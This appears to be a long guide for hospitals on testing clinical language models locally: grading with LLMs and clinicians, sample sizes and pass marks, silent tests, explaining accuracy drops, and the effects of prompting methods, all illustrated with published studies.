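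| What the grader judged | LLM grader with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery answers, four categories | 0.85 | not reported |
| Eye answers, accuracy | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Eye answers, completeness | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Suicide-risk conversations, safety | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The LLM agreed with the senior eye doctor on accuracy more closely than a resident did. It did worse on completeness, which requires noticing what an answer leaves out. *Artificial Authority*, a review, reports a similar weakness in judging empathy and how severe a harm would be. An LLM can therefore do much of the factual checking, but clinicians should still grade harm.

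LLM graders also seem to score LLM writing more highly. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 gave higher marks to patient messages drafted by a GPT-4 system than to those drafted by clinicians. The paper suggests GPT-4 recognised its own style. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also gave the GPT-4 drafts higher marks, so a general preference for fluent, polished text would explain the result just as well, and using a grader from another company may not remove the bias. Li and colleagues list some partial remedies: hiding which model wrote an answer, randomising the order, controlling for length and repeating the grading.

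Before relying on an LLM grader, a hospital should test it on local answers. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes a thorough method. It compared the median score from seven human reviewers with the median from seven runs of the grader, then replaced individual reviewers with the grader to see whether the panel became less consistent. A smaller hospital could have two clinicians regrade a random sample, including answers the LLM had passed, because nobody would otherwise read those.

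### Grading errors by possible harm

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an LLM adviser. The panel found that the advice on managing the patient followed local guidelines in 1,455 encounters (99%), but that 115 encounters (7.8%) included actively harmful recommendations. Since the management advice departed from the guidelines in only 14 encounters, a hospital that measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed at least 101 of the 115 encounters with harmful recommendations.

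Reviewers should therefore grade the severity of errors as well as count them. A short scale is enough, such as (1) no likely harm, (2) a delay or an unnecessary test, and (3) serious injury or death, with a written example of each level from the hospital's own specialty. They should grade omissions too. The Kenyan panel also counted benefits, and found 118 encounters in which the final record no longer contained a risk present in the clinician's first notes. Reporting only the 115 harmful encounters would have made the tool look worse than it was.

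### Comparing with current practice

Whether 85% accuracy is good depends on how accurate the staff are on the same cases, which could be 75% or 95%. Reviewers should therefore grade the staff's decisions by the same rule as the model's, without knowing which are which. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* shows how to do this at a modest cost. Ten clinicians each reviewed lists of diagnoses and orders for 80 visits. Each list came from one of two models or from the clinician who had treated the patient, and reviewers marked every item they disagreed with and anything missing. Each reviewer was paid $1,000, or $12.50 per visit.

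Testing the model and the staff on the same patients, as the Boston study did, also makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the result. Suppose that in 300 cases the model is right 255 times and the staff 240 times, a lead of 5 percentage points. If the model alone is right in 30 cases and the staff alone in 15, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 1 to 9 points. If those counts are 50 and 35 instead, the lead is still 5 points, but the interval runs from about −1 to 11, so the lead could be due to chance.

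The standard reviewers use to judge a model's answers still matters. In *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, an LLM's antibiotic choices for 493 admissions followed a set of prescribing rules more closely than the clinicians' choices did. The paper warns against taking this to mean that the model was clinically superior. No patient received the model's antibiotics, and a clinician who broke a rule may have had a good reason.

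### Sample size and the pass mark

For a model with accuracy p on n cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table shows this for an accuracy of 85%. The last column shows how high the true rate of harmful errors could still be if the test found none.

| Cases | 95% interval around 85% | Possible harm rate after no harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 points | up to about 10% |
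| 50 | ±10 points | up to about 6% |
| 300 | ±4 points | up to about 1% |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | up to about 0.3% |

The last column comes from a short calculation. If 1% of answers were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit. In a department that sees 50,000 patients a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 harmful answers, and finding none in 300 test cases isn't enough to confidently rule out a rate just below that.

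Measuring a model's accuracy in subgroups takes the most cases. If one patient in ten doesn't speak the local language, a consecutive sample of 300 will include about 30 of them, and the estimate of the model's accuracy for these patients will be uncertain by 13 percentage points either way. A team that needs a more precise estimate for this group should collect extra cases from it.

The team should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because people who have spent months on a project may be tempted to accept a score that falls short. The rule could be that the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy must be above 80% and that no answer may fall in the worst harm grade. With 300 cases, the first condition requires 253 correct answers. A model whose true accuracy is 85% would meet that condition in only about two tests out of three, so a hospital that wants to avoid rejecting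 good models needs more cases or a lower pass mark. The primary care study also set its margin in advance. It would treat the sources as equivalent if they differed by no more than one disagreement per visit.

A single run can also miss unstable answers. For example, a model might always be right on 80% of cases, always wrong on 10%, and right half the time on the remaining 10%. It would score about 85% on every run, but for one patient in ten its advice would depend on chance. Running each case three times would reveal inconsistent answers for most of these patients. Taking the majority answer would not help them, because it would still be right only half the time.

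### Running a silent test

In a silent test, the frozen model runs on current patients inside the hospital's live systems, but the treating clinicians don't see its output. *STEP* (2026) lists problems that tests on old records tend to miss. For instance, the live data feed may differ from the research copy, or a value that appears in every old record may not exist yet when the model has to answer. In the potassium example, a silent test would show whether the agent finds laboratory results under the codes the hospital uses today. *STEP* also cites a review that found 75 silent tests of medical AI in 16 countries.

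*The silent trial*, an older study that did not involve an LLM, tested a model that predicted a blocked kidney in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently. The researchers traced the problem to changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. A vendor's claim of a test in "shadow mode" is worth checking, because some researchers use the term for tests on old records, as in the antibiotic study's "retrospective shadow-mode" evaluation.

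*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a silent test of an LLM in two emergency departments in San Diego. The hospitals already had COMPOSER, a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. The researchers added Mixtral 8x7B, an open LLM, to reduce false alarms. A COMPOSER score above 0.75 still triggered an alert alone. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the LLM searched the notes for signs such as fever, low urine output or a positive flu test, and a formula used these signs to rank sepsis against 18 other conditions. The system then sent an alert if sepsis ranked in the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. The LLM answered each question three times, and the system used the majority answer.

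The team tuned the system on visits from September 2023 and tested it on visits from October to December. From 1 May to 15 June 2024 it ran silently on 754 visits, 139 of them by patients who developed sepsis.

| Measure | With LLM, old records | With LLM, silent test | COMPOSER alone, silent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.9% | 58.2% | 25.1% |
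| F1 score | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 0.87 | 0.86 | 3.4 |

Performance remained similar on live notes, some of them unfinished, and the LLM removed about three quarters of COMPOSER's false alarms without missing more patients. Hiding the display also kept the alerts from influencing which patients were counted as having sepsis. The study's definition of sepsis included at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so a visible alert could have appeared correct only because it prompted clinicians to give that treatment.

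Several details weaken this result. With 139 septic patients, the sensitivity is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate drop. The study also included only patients whose COMPOSER score had passed 0.5 at least once. Septic patients who never passed that score weren't counted as misses, so if there were any, sensitivity across the whole department must be lower. The scoring rule was also lenient. According to the paper, an alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was in the top five, but an alert for any other patient counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. Nurses would therefore have seen some false alerts that this rule didn't count.

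Two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The abstract reports this as 62% who "had bacterial infections", which is a stronger claim. The silent test took place in the hospitals that supplied the tuning data, so it covers a different time period but not a new hospital.

The length of a silent test depends on how many cases it needs. At San Diego's rate of about three septic patients a day, collecting 300 would take a little over three months. The test can't show how clinicians would respond to the output, so that has to be studied through trials and monitoring in live care.

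### What guidelines and regulators ask for

The best-known guidelines address how researchers describe or conduct a study, and a hospital can borrow from them. TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting checklist for studies of language models. DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when a few clinicians begin to use a tool with patients, and includes items on safety, workflow and how people respond to the output. According to Yost and colleagues, complete reporting does not make a study unbiased, and reporting has not improved since TRIPOD-LLM appeared. They add that no guideline requires researchers to measure how often a model invents information, so a hospital has to include that measurement in its own testing plan.

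American law leaves local testing largely to the hospital. The exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act, which the FDA's decision support guidance interprets, depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. It does not require the hospital to measure accuracy on its own patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that an American ethics board can usually give a silent test a faster review, but must still decide whether the software is a medical device and require checks for bias across patient groups.

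The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body. Hospitals that use such software will have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they will also have to make sure it is relevant and representative for the intended use, which will be hard to show without some local testing. Legislators have postponed these duties, which did not yet apply in October 2026.

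No authority has yet set a standard design for silent tests. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international group, Project CANAIRI, that is writing guidance on these tests. The group's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent tests to be a mandatory part of adopting medical AI.

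## Finding why accuracy fell

Suppose a vendor reports 84% accuracy for a model, but a hospital measures 70%. The hospital could rewrite the prompt, add a list of local test codes, limit the model to certain patients or reject it. The right choice depends on why accuracy fell. If it fell because the hospital sees more patients with difficult conditions, for example, a list of test codes won't help.

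### Splitting the drop into two parts

The first step needs only arithmetic. The team sorts the cases into groups, such as common and rare conditions. For each group, it notes the share of all cases and the model's accuracy, in both the source and the target setting. The change in overall accuracy is then the sum of two parts:

change = Σ (new share − old share) × old accuracy + Σ new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy)

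Σ is the sum over all groups. The first part is the effect of case mix, and the second is the effect of changes in performance within the groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form of this split that does not need separate groups. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) links the split to the Oaxaca–Blinder method, which economists have used since 1973 to explain disparities.

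| | Old share | New share | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Case-mix part | Within-group part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 80% | 50% | 90% | 85% | −27 | −2.5 |
| Rare cases | 20% | 50% | 60% | 55% | +18 | −2.5 |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 84% | 70% | −9 | −5 |

Of the 14 points lost, 9 come from case mix and 5 from worse performance within the groups. Only the total of the case-mix column has a clear meaning. The +18 is positive because there are more rare cases, not because they helped accuracy.

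If the team fixed everything that had lowered accuracy within the groups, the overall score would rise only to 75%. To return to 84%, the model would have to do better than it did in the source setting, or the hospital would have to stop using it for rare cases.

The split is an estimate, and it can also depend on the order of the calculation. If the hospital tested 300 cases, half of them rare, the 5 points are uncertain by about 5 points either way, even if the source figures are accurate. To see the effect of order, suppose accuracy stayed at 90% on common cases and fell from 60% to 50% on rare ones. The total drop is again 14 points, and the formula again gives 9 and 5. Using the new accuracy in the first part and the old shares in the second would give 12 and 2. Both versions are valid, so the team should choose one before it sees the results.

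The choice of groups matters more. In the earlier example of templated notes, the model made more errors in one hospital only because more of that hospital's notes contained templates. Grouping notes by whether they contain templates would correctly show a change in case mix, but grouping them by diagnosis could make the same errors look like a loss of performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) points out that different shifts can produce the same drop in accuracy, so an analyst has to state the candidate causes before dividing the drop among them.

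Some patient groups may appear only in the target setting. If a model was tested in a hospital without a dialysis unit, for example, there is no earlier measure of its accuracy on dialysis patients. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare performance only on the kinds of cases found in both settings, and add a separate term for cases that were rare or absent in the source. They suggest different remedies for each term. Most involve new training data, but giving the model more information about each case can also be used with a frozen model.

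A hospital needs the source results for each group to do this calculation, but vendors often publish only the overall score. The team should ask the vendor for the breakdown, or run the model on a public set of cases and sort the results by group.

### Changing one thing at a time

The within-group part could have many causes, including longer records, missing results or a different definition of sepsis. To tell them apart, the team can rerun the model on the same cases, changing one thing and keeping the model version, prompt and grader the same. For instance, if accuracy recovers when staff write out every local abbreviation, the abbreviations were part of the problem.

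The rerun should include cases the model got right as well as those it got wrong. Some answers vary by chance, so rerunning only the failures would make almost any change look like an improvement. Running the unchanged cases twice shows how much variation to expect.

The team also has to count both the correct answers that became wrong and the wrong answers that became correct. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave models 40 cases in which a patient's account contradicted the medical findings, such as a patient who denied drinking despite blood tests that suggested otherwise. GPT-5 got 33 of the cases right without the contradiction, but got 9 of those wrong with it, which the paper reports as a flip rate of 27%. It also corrected 5 of its 7 earlier errors, so its total fell only from 33 to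 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek lost 2 correct answers and gained 6, so its total rose by 4.

The table lists the main causes to check. The last column shows whether researchers demonstrated each cause by changing the input or inferred it by comparing hospitals or reasoning about how they differ.

| Possible cause | Test on the same cases | Likely remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
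| Answer format | Ask for the answer in another format and have a person grade it | Change the output instructions or the grader | Experiment |
| Long record | Give the model only the key facts, then the full record | Let the model search the record | Experiment, though the effect of length alone is disputed |
| Missing information | Add the missing item by hand, or delete it from complete cases | Repair the data feed, or have the model ask for the item | Experiment |
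| Irrelevant text | Remove it, or add it to clean cases | Filter out templates and copied text | Experiment |
| Record layout | Convert the same records to the source layout | Translate codes and table names | Mostly inference |
| Local abbreviations | Write them out in full | Add a glossary to the input | Inference |
| Local guideline or drug list | Add the local text to the input | Keep that text in the input and up to date | Inference |
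| Definition of the right answer | Have clinicians from both hospitals label the cases | Agree on a definition and state it in the prompt | Mostly inference |

Answer format is a good place to start because it takes little time to check. As described earlier, Guo and colleagues, among others, changed scores by altering only the exam options. Reading a few dozen wrong answers often shows whether the model gave correct answers that the grader couldn't parse.

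Two causes can also act together. For example, an abbreviation might confuse the model only when the note is long, and a team that changes one thing at a time could miss this. Once the team has found changes that help, it should test them together, then confirm the result on new cases, because it chose the changes to fit the old ones.

### Long and incomplete records

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in pregnancy care, based on the records of 976 patients at a Chinese hospital. Each model answered every question once with only the key evidence, once with all records from the same day, and once with the patient's full history up to that point. The full history averaged about 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

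| Model | Key evidence only | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.7% | 48.6% | 51.1% |

All 17 models were less accurate with the full history than with the key evidence alone, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. Because the questions were the same, the input must have caused the difference. But the key-evidence version was shorter, contained no distractions and showed the model which facts mattered, so the experiment can't separate these effects. Gemini 3 Flash still got 21% of the questions wrong with the key evidence alone, compared with 31% with the full history, so better access to the record would remove only about a third of its errors.

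This study comes closest to testing the effect of missing information when it compares same-day records with the full history. Same-day records are shorter but can lack an earlier scan or blood test that the decision depends on. Fourteen models did better with the full history, by up to 6.7 points, so the additional information usually helped more than the additional text hurt. Of the five models that can read fewer than 256,000 tokens at once, three did worse with the full history, all of them medical models. The other two, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-4-E4B, did better, although Xiang and colleagues say that models with this limit did worse.

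Other studies also found that shortening records can lower accuracy. In *CliCARE* (2025), models generally did better on cancer records when they could read 20,000 tokens than when they could read only 2,000 or 8,000. Liao and colleagues reduced the text an agent could read at once from 64,000 to 8,000 tokens. Two of the three agent designs they compared then found fewer of the right diagnoses, while the third, their own, found about as many as before.

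Xiang and colleagues also grouped the questions by record length and found lower accuracy on longer records. This is weaker evidence that length itself reduces accuracy, because patients with long records may also have more complicated pregnancies. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) includes the same caution about its own results, in which accuracy fell sharply on longer records for some models and hardly at all for others. In *MedicalBench* (2026), note length had almost no correlation with GPT-5's accuracy at extracting medical concepts (r = 0.02).

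Researchers disagree about whether longer input lowers accuracy by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell even when the irrelevant text was replaced with blank space or hidden from the model. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduced the effect of hiding text but argues that hiding it creates gaps unlike anything in a model's training. In one of its tests, accuracy fell by 46 points when 32,000 tokens of filler were hidden but did not fall when the same filler was visible. On general knowledge questions, a small model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with blank space. A hospital testing the effect of length should therefore pad its cases with ordinary, neutral text.

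A fact's position in the record may also affect accuracy. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes models finding facts in the middle of a long record less reliably than facts near either end. But it is a small proof of concept, and its standard retrieval methods answered at most 2.6% of questions correctly even when they had found the right sentence, so something besides position was causing errors. A team can test whether position matters by moving the decisive fact to the end of the record.

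The evidence on remedies favours letting the model search repeatedly. Xiang and colleagues compared several ways of reading the full history, using three Qwen3.5 models that averaged 59.6% when they read it all at once. An agent that searched repeatedly for relevant evidence reached 64.2% with slightly more tokens. Retrieving passages in a single step gave 58.9% with about a seventh of the tokens, and regular summaries gave 57.9% with twice as many.

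Retrieval did better in some other studies. *EHR-RAG* (2026) reports better predictions of length of stay and readmission, though it used a more elaborate method, tested by its own developers. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that retrieval worked better overall than reading the full notes, but that the full notes were better for following a patient over time. A hospital should compare retrieval with full notes on its own task.

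Failures can also cluster in particular patients. Among 240 patients with two questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5 got the second question right 61.4% of the time if it had got the first right, and 48.8% if it had not. Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no difference. If a few patients account for many of the errors, their records are a good place to look for the cause. When failures cluster, two cases from one patient provide less information than cases from two patients, so confidence intervals that treat cases as independent will be too narrow.

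### Irrelevant text

Real clinical notes contain old findings, copied paragraphs and remarks irrelevant to the decision. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of such noise by adding 30% to 50% irrelevant information to 40 cases. In one, a patient with chest pain also mentions a television gala, poor heating and a lost insurance card. The full test set had 240 items, 40 for each of six kinds of change.

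On the clean cases, the seven models were almost equally good at reporting the key facts, with recall between 0.925 and 0.950. With noise, their scores on an index that Shen and colleagues devised ranged from 0.64 to 4.98, a 7.8-fold spread. The index is:

index = recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens in the reply + 1)

Purity is the share of facts in the reply that match the answer key, so replies score higher on the index when they are complete, correct and short.

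The 7.8-fold figure overstates the effect of noise, because the models had similar recall but different index scores even on clean cases. A compressed version of Qwen3-32B scored 2.67 on clean cases, about half of GPT-5's score. The fall from each model's own clean score is more informative. It was 2% for GPT-5, 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 10% for DeepSeek, 14% for Qwen3-Max and 60% for the compressed model. With noise, the four large models scored between 4.01 and 4.98, so most of the spread came from the three smaller ones.

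The paper also doesn't explain the scale of the index. Recall and purity can't exceed 1, and the divisor is at least 1 for any reply of nine tokens or more, so the printed formula can't give such a reply a score above 1. If the researchers multiplied every score by the same number, the ratios would still hold, but the paper doesn't mention any such scaling.

The noisy cases also differed from the clean ones in their wording. The clean version of the chest pain case is a brief clinical summary, while the noisy version is in the patient's own words, with pain "like a mountain pressing down". Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from everyday language rather than irrelevant text. Clinicians from a single institution wrote the cases, and an LLM graded the replies, although its grades agreed well with those of two clinicians on a sample.

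The results give hospitals that run small or compressed models good reason to test them on untidy notes. They don't show that compression caused the problem, because the study compared the compressed Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Max, a different model, and did not include the uncompressed Qwen3-32B.

Experiments that measured accuracy support the broader finding. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added distracting statements, such as ones that used a medical word in a non-medical sense, to exam-style questions, and accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025), irrelevant medical text in neurosurgery questions lowered accuracy by 5.6% to 20.4% in general open models and by 1.4% to 6.7% in proprietary ones. These models are all older than those a hospital would buy now, but the gap between stronger and weaker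 models matches the one Shen and colleagues found.

Misleading text can also lower accuracy. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) added passages of 1, 10 or 20 sentences to medical questions. Longer misleading passages reduced accuracy more for GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B, while for Claude Sonnet 4 the additional harm tapered off as the passages grew. An outdated diagnosis copied from note to note could have a similar effect, so a team that removes irrelevant text should also look for statements that are no longer true.

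### Record layout and local rules

Liao and colleagues ran the same agents on MIMIC-IV and the older MIMIC-III, two databases from one Boston hospital that have different tables and record different amounts of data. The table shows F1 scores for a basic agent using a small Qwen3 model.

| What the agent had to predict | MIMIC-IV, common conditions | MIMIC-IV, rare conditions | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
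| Diagnoses | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Procedures | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.012 |
| Microbiology tests | 0.127 | 0.055 | 0.187 |
| Transfers between wards | 0.277 | 0.220 | 0.327 |
| Average of all six tasks | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.132 |

The agent found almost none of the right procedures in the older database, and a mismatch in tables or codes might explain this. But it did better there on microbiology tests and transfers. The patients and the lists of correct answers also differed between the databases, so layout is only one possible explanation. Converting the same patients' records from one layout to the other would be a cleaner test.

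Singh and colleagues traced a readmission model's drop in accuracy to one field in the patient record. They moved the model, which was not an LLM, from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. Their analysis linked the drop to the number of emergency visits, which seemed to differ between the hospitals both in its values and in its relationship to readmission. This combination can mean that a field's definition has changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted the number of visits differently.

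After they corrected the field, the change in patient characteristics no longer caused a significant drop in any group. This is good evidence that the field was part of the cause, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect disappeared entirely. Because they fixed the data, the correction would have worked equally well with a frozen model.

The argument that local abbreviations, guidelines and drug lists lower accuracy rests more on reasoning. An agent can't order a drug under the right code if it hasn't been given the code, as in the potassium example, and "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. These examples don't show how much accuracy a model loses at a given hospital. The team can measure that by adding the local drug list or writing out the abbreviations, then rerunning the same cases.

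### Different definitions of the right answer

A model's score can fall even if its answers stay the same, because a new hospital may label the same cases differently. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time by the source hospital's definition, and the target hospital labels 10% of the same cases the other way. If these disagreements are unrelated to the model's errors, its score will fall to 78%. Of this, 76.5 points come from answers that are correct under both definitions, and 1.5 from answers that were wrong under the source hospital's definition but are correct under the target's.

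For example, a hospital that defines sepsis more broadly than the San Diego study, which required four days of intravenous antibiotics, would count some of the same alerts differently. The formula at the start of this section can't distinguish a change in definition from a real loss of ability, because both appear as lower accuracy within groups.

A model's accuracy may fall at a new hospital because clinicians there define the labels differently or because the model makes more errors on their patients. To find out which, clinicians from both hospitals can label the same sample of local cases without seeing the model's answers or each other's labels. The team then scores the model against each set of labels. Suppose accuracy fell from 85% to 78%. If the model scores 85% by the source hospital's labels and 78% by the local ones, the difference in definition explains the gap. If it scores 78%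 by both, it is probably less accurate on these patients. Two clinicians from each hospital should label the cases so that the team can measure how much colleagues disagree before attributing disagreement to a difference between hospitals.

Differences in labelling may explain some of the drops in accuracy described earlier, including those between American and Pakistani notes and between the two Taiwanese hospitals. In both cases, this is an inference from how the researchers obtained the correct answers, not from having labellers in both settings label the same records.

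If the local definition reflects how the hospital has decided to treat patients, the hospital should state it in the prompt and test again. If the definition comes from inconsistent coding or an outdated form, the hospital should correct the labels, because otherwise it would adjust the model to reproduce its own mistakes.

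## Adapting a model with local instructions, documents and rules

A team that knows why accuracy fell can often recover part of the loss without changing the model's weights. The simplest approach is to rewrite the instructions. If that isn't enough, the team can add worked examples, connect the model to local documents, and check its answers against fixed rules. Each addition makes the system more work to set up and maintain.

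Antibiotic choice is a good test of these methods because the right drug depends partly on which bacteria are common locally. Models without local information choose antibiotics poorly. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review, reports that LLMs agreed with infection specialists only about half the time across 12 studies. In one study of 44 real patients, 16% of GPT-4's recommendations were potentially harmful, and some were for drugs that would not have worked against the infection.

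An invented patient shows what each method adds. A 71-year-old woman with a past severe allergic reaction to the antibiotic ceftriaxone arrives with a kidney infection. Her kidneys filter only 25 millilitres of blood per minute, far below normal. In this hospital, 35% of the *E. coli* bacteria found in urine samples resist ciprofloxacin, a common textbook choice that seems even more suitable because of her allergy.

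### Instructions

The quickest remedy is to add one line to the prompt stating the local rate of resistance to ciprofloxacin. This takes a few minutes and a set of test cases. The model could then avoid recommending ciprofloxacin, but it would have to pick a replacement based on its general training and might name a drug the pharmacy doesn't stock.

That line gives the model a fact it lacked. Much of the research on prompts concerns instructions for working through a case, which have less predictable effects. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual. They compared a plain prompt with MedPrompt, which earlier researchers had tested mainly on exam questions. MedPrompt instructs the model to reason step by step, shows it three solved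 cases, and combines its answers to three versions of the question, each with the options in a different order.

MedPrompt helped most with choosing diagnostic tests, the task on which all three models had been weakest. GPT-4o's score rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5. But GPT-4o's score on differential diagnosis fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and most of the models also got worse at recommending treatments. A hospital that evaluated the new prompt only on choosing diagnostic tests would have missed these declines.

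The study measured recall, which a model can raise by selecting more answers, so some of the gain in test selection could have come from ordering more tests. The drop in differential diagnosis could likewise mean that GPT-4o listed fewer conditions. The samples were small. Only 21 cases asked about tests, and about 30% of those supplied the examples. Few of the differences were statistically significant.

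The way Chai and Zomorrodi split the cases probably made MedPrompt look worse than it is. They put a case in the pool of examples if a model's step-by-step answer to it was right, and in the test set if the answer was wrong. The test set therefore contained more of the cases on which step-by-step reasoning had already failed. This makes MedPrompt's gains more convincing and its losses less convincing.

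The researchers also compared each model's default temperature with a temperature of zero, which makes answers less random. Accuracy did not differ significantly on any task, so a team that wants more accurate answers should work on the prompt first.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

MedPrompt combines several changes, so its results don't isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested step-by-step reasoning separately on 95 models and 87 tasks. The tasks come from *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did every task twice, once when asked for only the answer and once when asked to reason step by step before answering.

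Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) did worse with the step-by-step request. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 for five of them.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 40.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct (2507) | 34.1 | 36.2 |

The drops were small for most of the stronger models and larger for many weaker ones. Ten of the 13 models that improved gained less than 1 point. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four open models with four other prompt wordings, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

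The average covers very different tasks, from making a diagnosis to marking every drug name in a note, which involves little reasoning. Format errors may also explain part of the loss, because a long explanation gives a model more chances to break the required format. For one analysis, the researchers kept only models that gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time when asked to reason, which suggests that some models often gave invalid answers.

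These results do not show that reasoning itself is harmful. Reasoning models already work through a problem before answering, so a step-by-step prompt only adds a request for a written explanation. Qwen3 8B has a setting that turns built-in reasoning on or off. When asked only for the answer, it scored 40.0 with reasoning on and 33.9 with it off. With it off, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score slightly, to 33.3. A team should therefore start with built-in reasoning on and a prompt that asks only for the answer, then check whether also asking for step-by-step reasoning helps.

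Hospitals may want a written explanation anyway, so that clinicians can check it. Wu and colleagues used another model, o3, to check the explanations for errors on three difficult tasks. It found claims unsupported by the record or by medical knowledge in 7.7% of GPT-4o's explanations and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models. A clinical expert agreed with nearly all the errors that o3 flagged. The expert's check doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed, so the true rates could be higher.

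*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found a similar drop on exam questions. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, answered 47.6% of 4,183 MedMCQA questions correctly when asked directly and 41.9% when asked to reason. Reasoning corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right answers wrong. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named atropine as the antidote, then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse.

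The size of this drop is less certain because the researchers limited each reply to 256 tokens and marked any reply without a readable answer as wrong. A model that was still reasoning at the limit would have been marked wrong even if it was on track to give the right answer. A hospital should set a generous token limit before concluding that the reasoning is at fault.

### Worked examples from local cases

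Staff can also show the model solved cases, an approach called few-shot prompting. It needs a pool of past local cases with answers that clinicians have checked. For each new patient, software picks a few of these cases and puts them in the prompt with their answers.

The software can pick cases at random or look for similar ones. To find similar cases, an embedding model turns each case into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program does the same for the new patient and selects the cases with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors align:

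cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In Chai and Zomorrodi's study, choosing the three most similar cases did not consistently work better than choosing three at random.

Examples in the prompt can also make a model less accurate. In the study by Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma 4B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 35.7% when the prompt included three fixed examples. This was about twice the loss from step-by-step reasoning. The model also began to favour some answer letters over others. The paper's measure of this imbalance rose from 0.14 to 0.47, but the printed formula can't give more than 0.38 if each letter is right equally often, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Three examples can't cover all four answer letters, and a small model may copy accidental patterns like this instead of learning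 the task.

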